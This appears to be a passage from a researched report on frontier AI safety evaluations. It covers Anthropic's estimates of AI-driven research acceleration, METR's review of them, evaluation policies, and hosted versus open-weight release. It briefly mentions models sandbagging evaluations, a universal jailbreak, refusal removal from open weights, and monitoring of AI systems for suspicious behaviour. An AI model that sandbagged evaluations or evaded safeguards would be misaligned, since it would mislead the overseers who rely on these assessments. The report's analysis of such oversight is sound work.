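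#### Faster researchers and faster progress

Some of the most dramatic numbers instead measure how much AI increases productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before.

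Neither figure measures the pace of progress. If AI does half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, so it moves about 1.85 times as fast overall. Even then, models may not improve 1.85 times as fast, because new ideas may get harder to find or experiments may have to wait for computing power.

#### What Anthropic withheld

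Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. So outsiders can't check whether METR or its critics are right about the most important part of the argument.

The closest thing to a real conflict is between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version put the speed-up below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible that the company exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions gave estimates below 2, but someone who read "less than a factor of 2" was unlikely to have guessed a figure as close to 2 as 1.97. METR judged that the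 public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

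So the September card and the November assessment mostly don't contradict each other. Both describe an acceleration close to the threshold, but they use different models and different rules about causes. Treating METR's interval loosely as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 40% chance that the index was growing at more than twice its old rate. At 40%, the formula above favours extra safeguards if a missed danger would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as needless safeguards. Anthropic didn't need to settle whether the index was growing at 1.7 or 2 times its old rate before preparing for the threshold.

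#### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help competitors accelerate. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

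Five days later, Anthropic changed its position. Zinner compares three versions of a passage in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both conclusions can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

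Basing the decision on an expectation makes sense here. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so a company that waits for them will always be late. But outsiders can't easily dispute an expectation. Anthropic didn't state which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and it redacted forecasts that METR had seen.

It is less clear what the declaration changed. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications". Under its policy, its plans for this stage include recording critical AI development activity and using AI to watch for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans to check its models' alignment systematically and to run internal tests of its safeguards that find more jailbreaks than all its bug-bounty participants combined. The policy recommends more demanding measures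 for the whole industry, but Anthropic won't commit to following them on its own.

### What policies require

Early policies tried to allow for late gains by setting a safety margin in advance. Barnett and Thiergart note that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks explicitly included a "safety buffer" between the warning sign and the dangerous capability, and that OpenAI's relied on one implicitly. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) and set its tests to give warning with a sixfold margin. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, several techniques each gave a gain larger than that margin.

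The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers the subject in the most detail. Signatories agree to elicit their models' capabilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could, and to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging. They also agree to keep a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and improvements after the assessment. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so two companies could comply with very different margins.

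The Code also requires a signatory to update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a late result, has seriously undermined its argument for the model's safety. New tools, further training or a larger computing budget could also do this. For its most capable models, the signatory generally has to update the report at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if nothing has changed.

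The federal testing framework in the United States is voluntary, so much of the practical guidance comes from the developers' own body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum describes a sequence of assessments in which a developer can first compare a new model with an older one that it already considers safe. If the new model is clearly better, the developer tests whether it removes a particular obstacle to serious harm, such as a lack of laboratory skill. If no obstacle remains, the developer simulates a large part of the attack. Even if a model's general scores are unimpressive, the Forum recommends a separate assessment when the model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, that experts think could change the risk.

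Some companies have committed to specific safeguards if a model crosses a threshold, while others reassess the remaining risk with safeguards in place and then decide what to do. A late result would probably change more at a company with specific commitments, because a company that reassesses the risk can keep its original decision by arguing that its existing safeguards are good enough.

External reviewers can also find fault with a company's argument without finding a new capability. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. This didn't show that the risk was high, but it should reopen the decision if the burden of proof is on the developer, because the developer no longer has the argument it relied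 on. If the burden is on the critics, the decision stands until somebody measures a danger.

### What should reopen a decision

A developer should reopen a decision if it would have decided differently had it known the new result at the time. The size of the change in score is therefore a poor guide. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered some time horizons by up to 20%, which matters only for a model within about 20% of a threshold. Astra was already rated Critical, so AISI's December result couldn't raise its rating, but the result could still be a reason to check whether the safeguards chosen in September were strong enough.

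Some results should reopen a decision even if no score has gone up. If a developer cleared a model because it failed a benchmark, and an audit then finds that a third of the tasks were broken, the failure no longer supports that decision. The same is true if transcripts show that the model refused most of the tasks or that the evaluators tested a weaker checkpoint than the one released.

A late result about one model can also undermine a safety decision about another. Suppose a developer releases model B because it is no more capable than model A, which the developer considers safe. If somebody later builds a scaffold that makes A dangerous, the argument for B fails too, even if nobody has tried the scaffold on B. A developer that relies on such comparisons needs a record of which decisions depend on which models.

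A change outside the model may matter as much as a new test. If somebody steals the model's weights, evaluators lose their advantage in access over attackers, and the old assessment no longer covers what the likely attackers can do. A large fall in token prices has a similar but milder effect.

Developers should be slower to remove safeguards than to add them, because a later test that finds nothing may have been weaker than the earlier one. The biology trial, for example, had too few successes to justify relaxing safeguards. A better reason to relax them would be a thorough negative result from a team with more skill and money than the expected attackers, preferably after outsiders have had some months to look for anything the team missed. Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, so negative results of that quality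 may become rarer.

### What a developer can undo

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can act on a late result within days by tightening a filter, removing a tool, restricting risky features to verified users or withdrawing the model. After AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI could update the safeguards for every user at once. This makes it more reasonable to release a hosted model while some uncertainty remains, provided someone is watching for late results and has the authority to act on them.

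Withdrawing a model from public use cannot undo an attack that has already happened or retrieve instructions that a user has already copied. It also does little about risks inside the company. The unreleased models in METR's assessment were already helping with research at Anthropic, and the relevant decision there is whether and how staff may keep using them.

Releasing a model's weights removes most of these options. Once people have downloaded it, the developer can't recall it or make anyone install a new safeguard, and users can train away its refusals.

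The original decision about an open model therefore has to allow for everything people may discover later. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that somebody finds a way to push the model over a dangerous threshold. The developer of a hosted model can accept that risk for a year and then reconsider. For an open model, the chance over five years is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

which is far above the 4.8% break-even point in the earlier example, and the developer has to accept all of it on the first day.

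Open release has advantages that this calculation leaves out. Many more researchers can study the model and build defences with it, so they may find its hidden abilities sooner. An open model also adds less risk if attackers can already download a better one. A developer that wants these benefits can offer the model on its own servers first, let outsiders try their best scaffolds for several months, and release the weights only if the results are still comfortably below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum lists how reversible a deployment is among the factors that affect when to test. Released weights cannot be recalled, so most of the testing has to come before the release.
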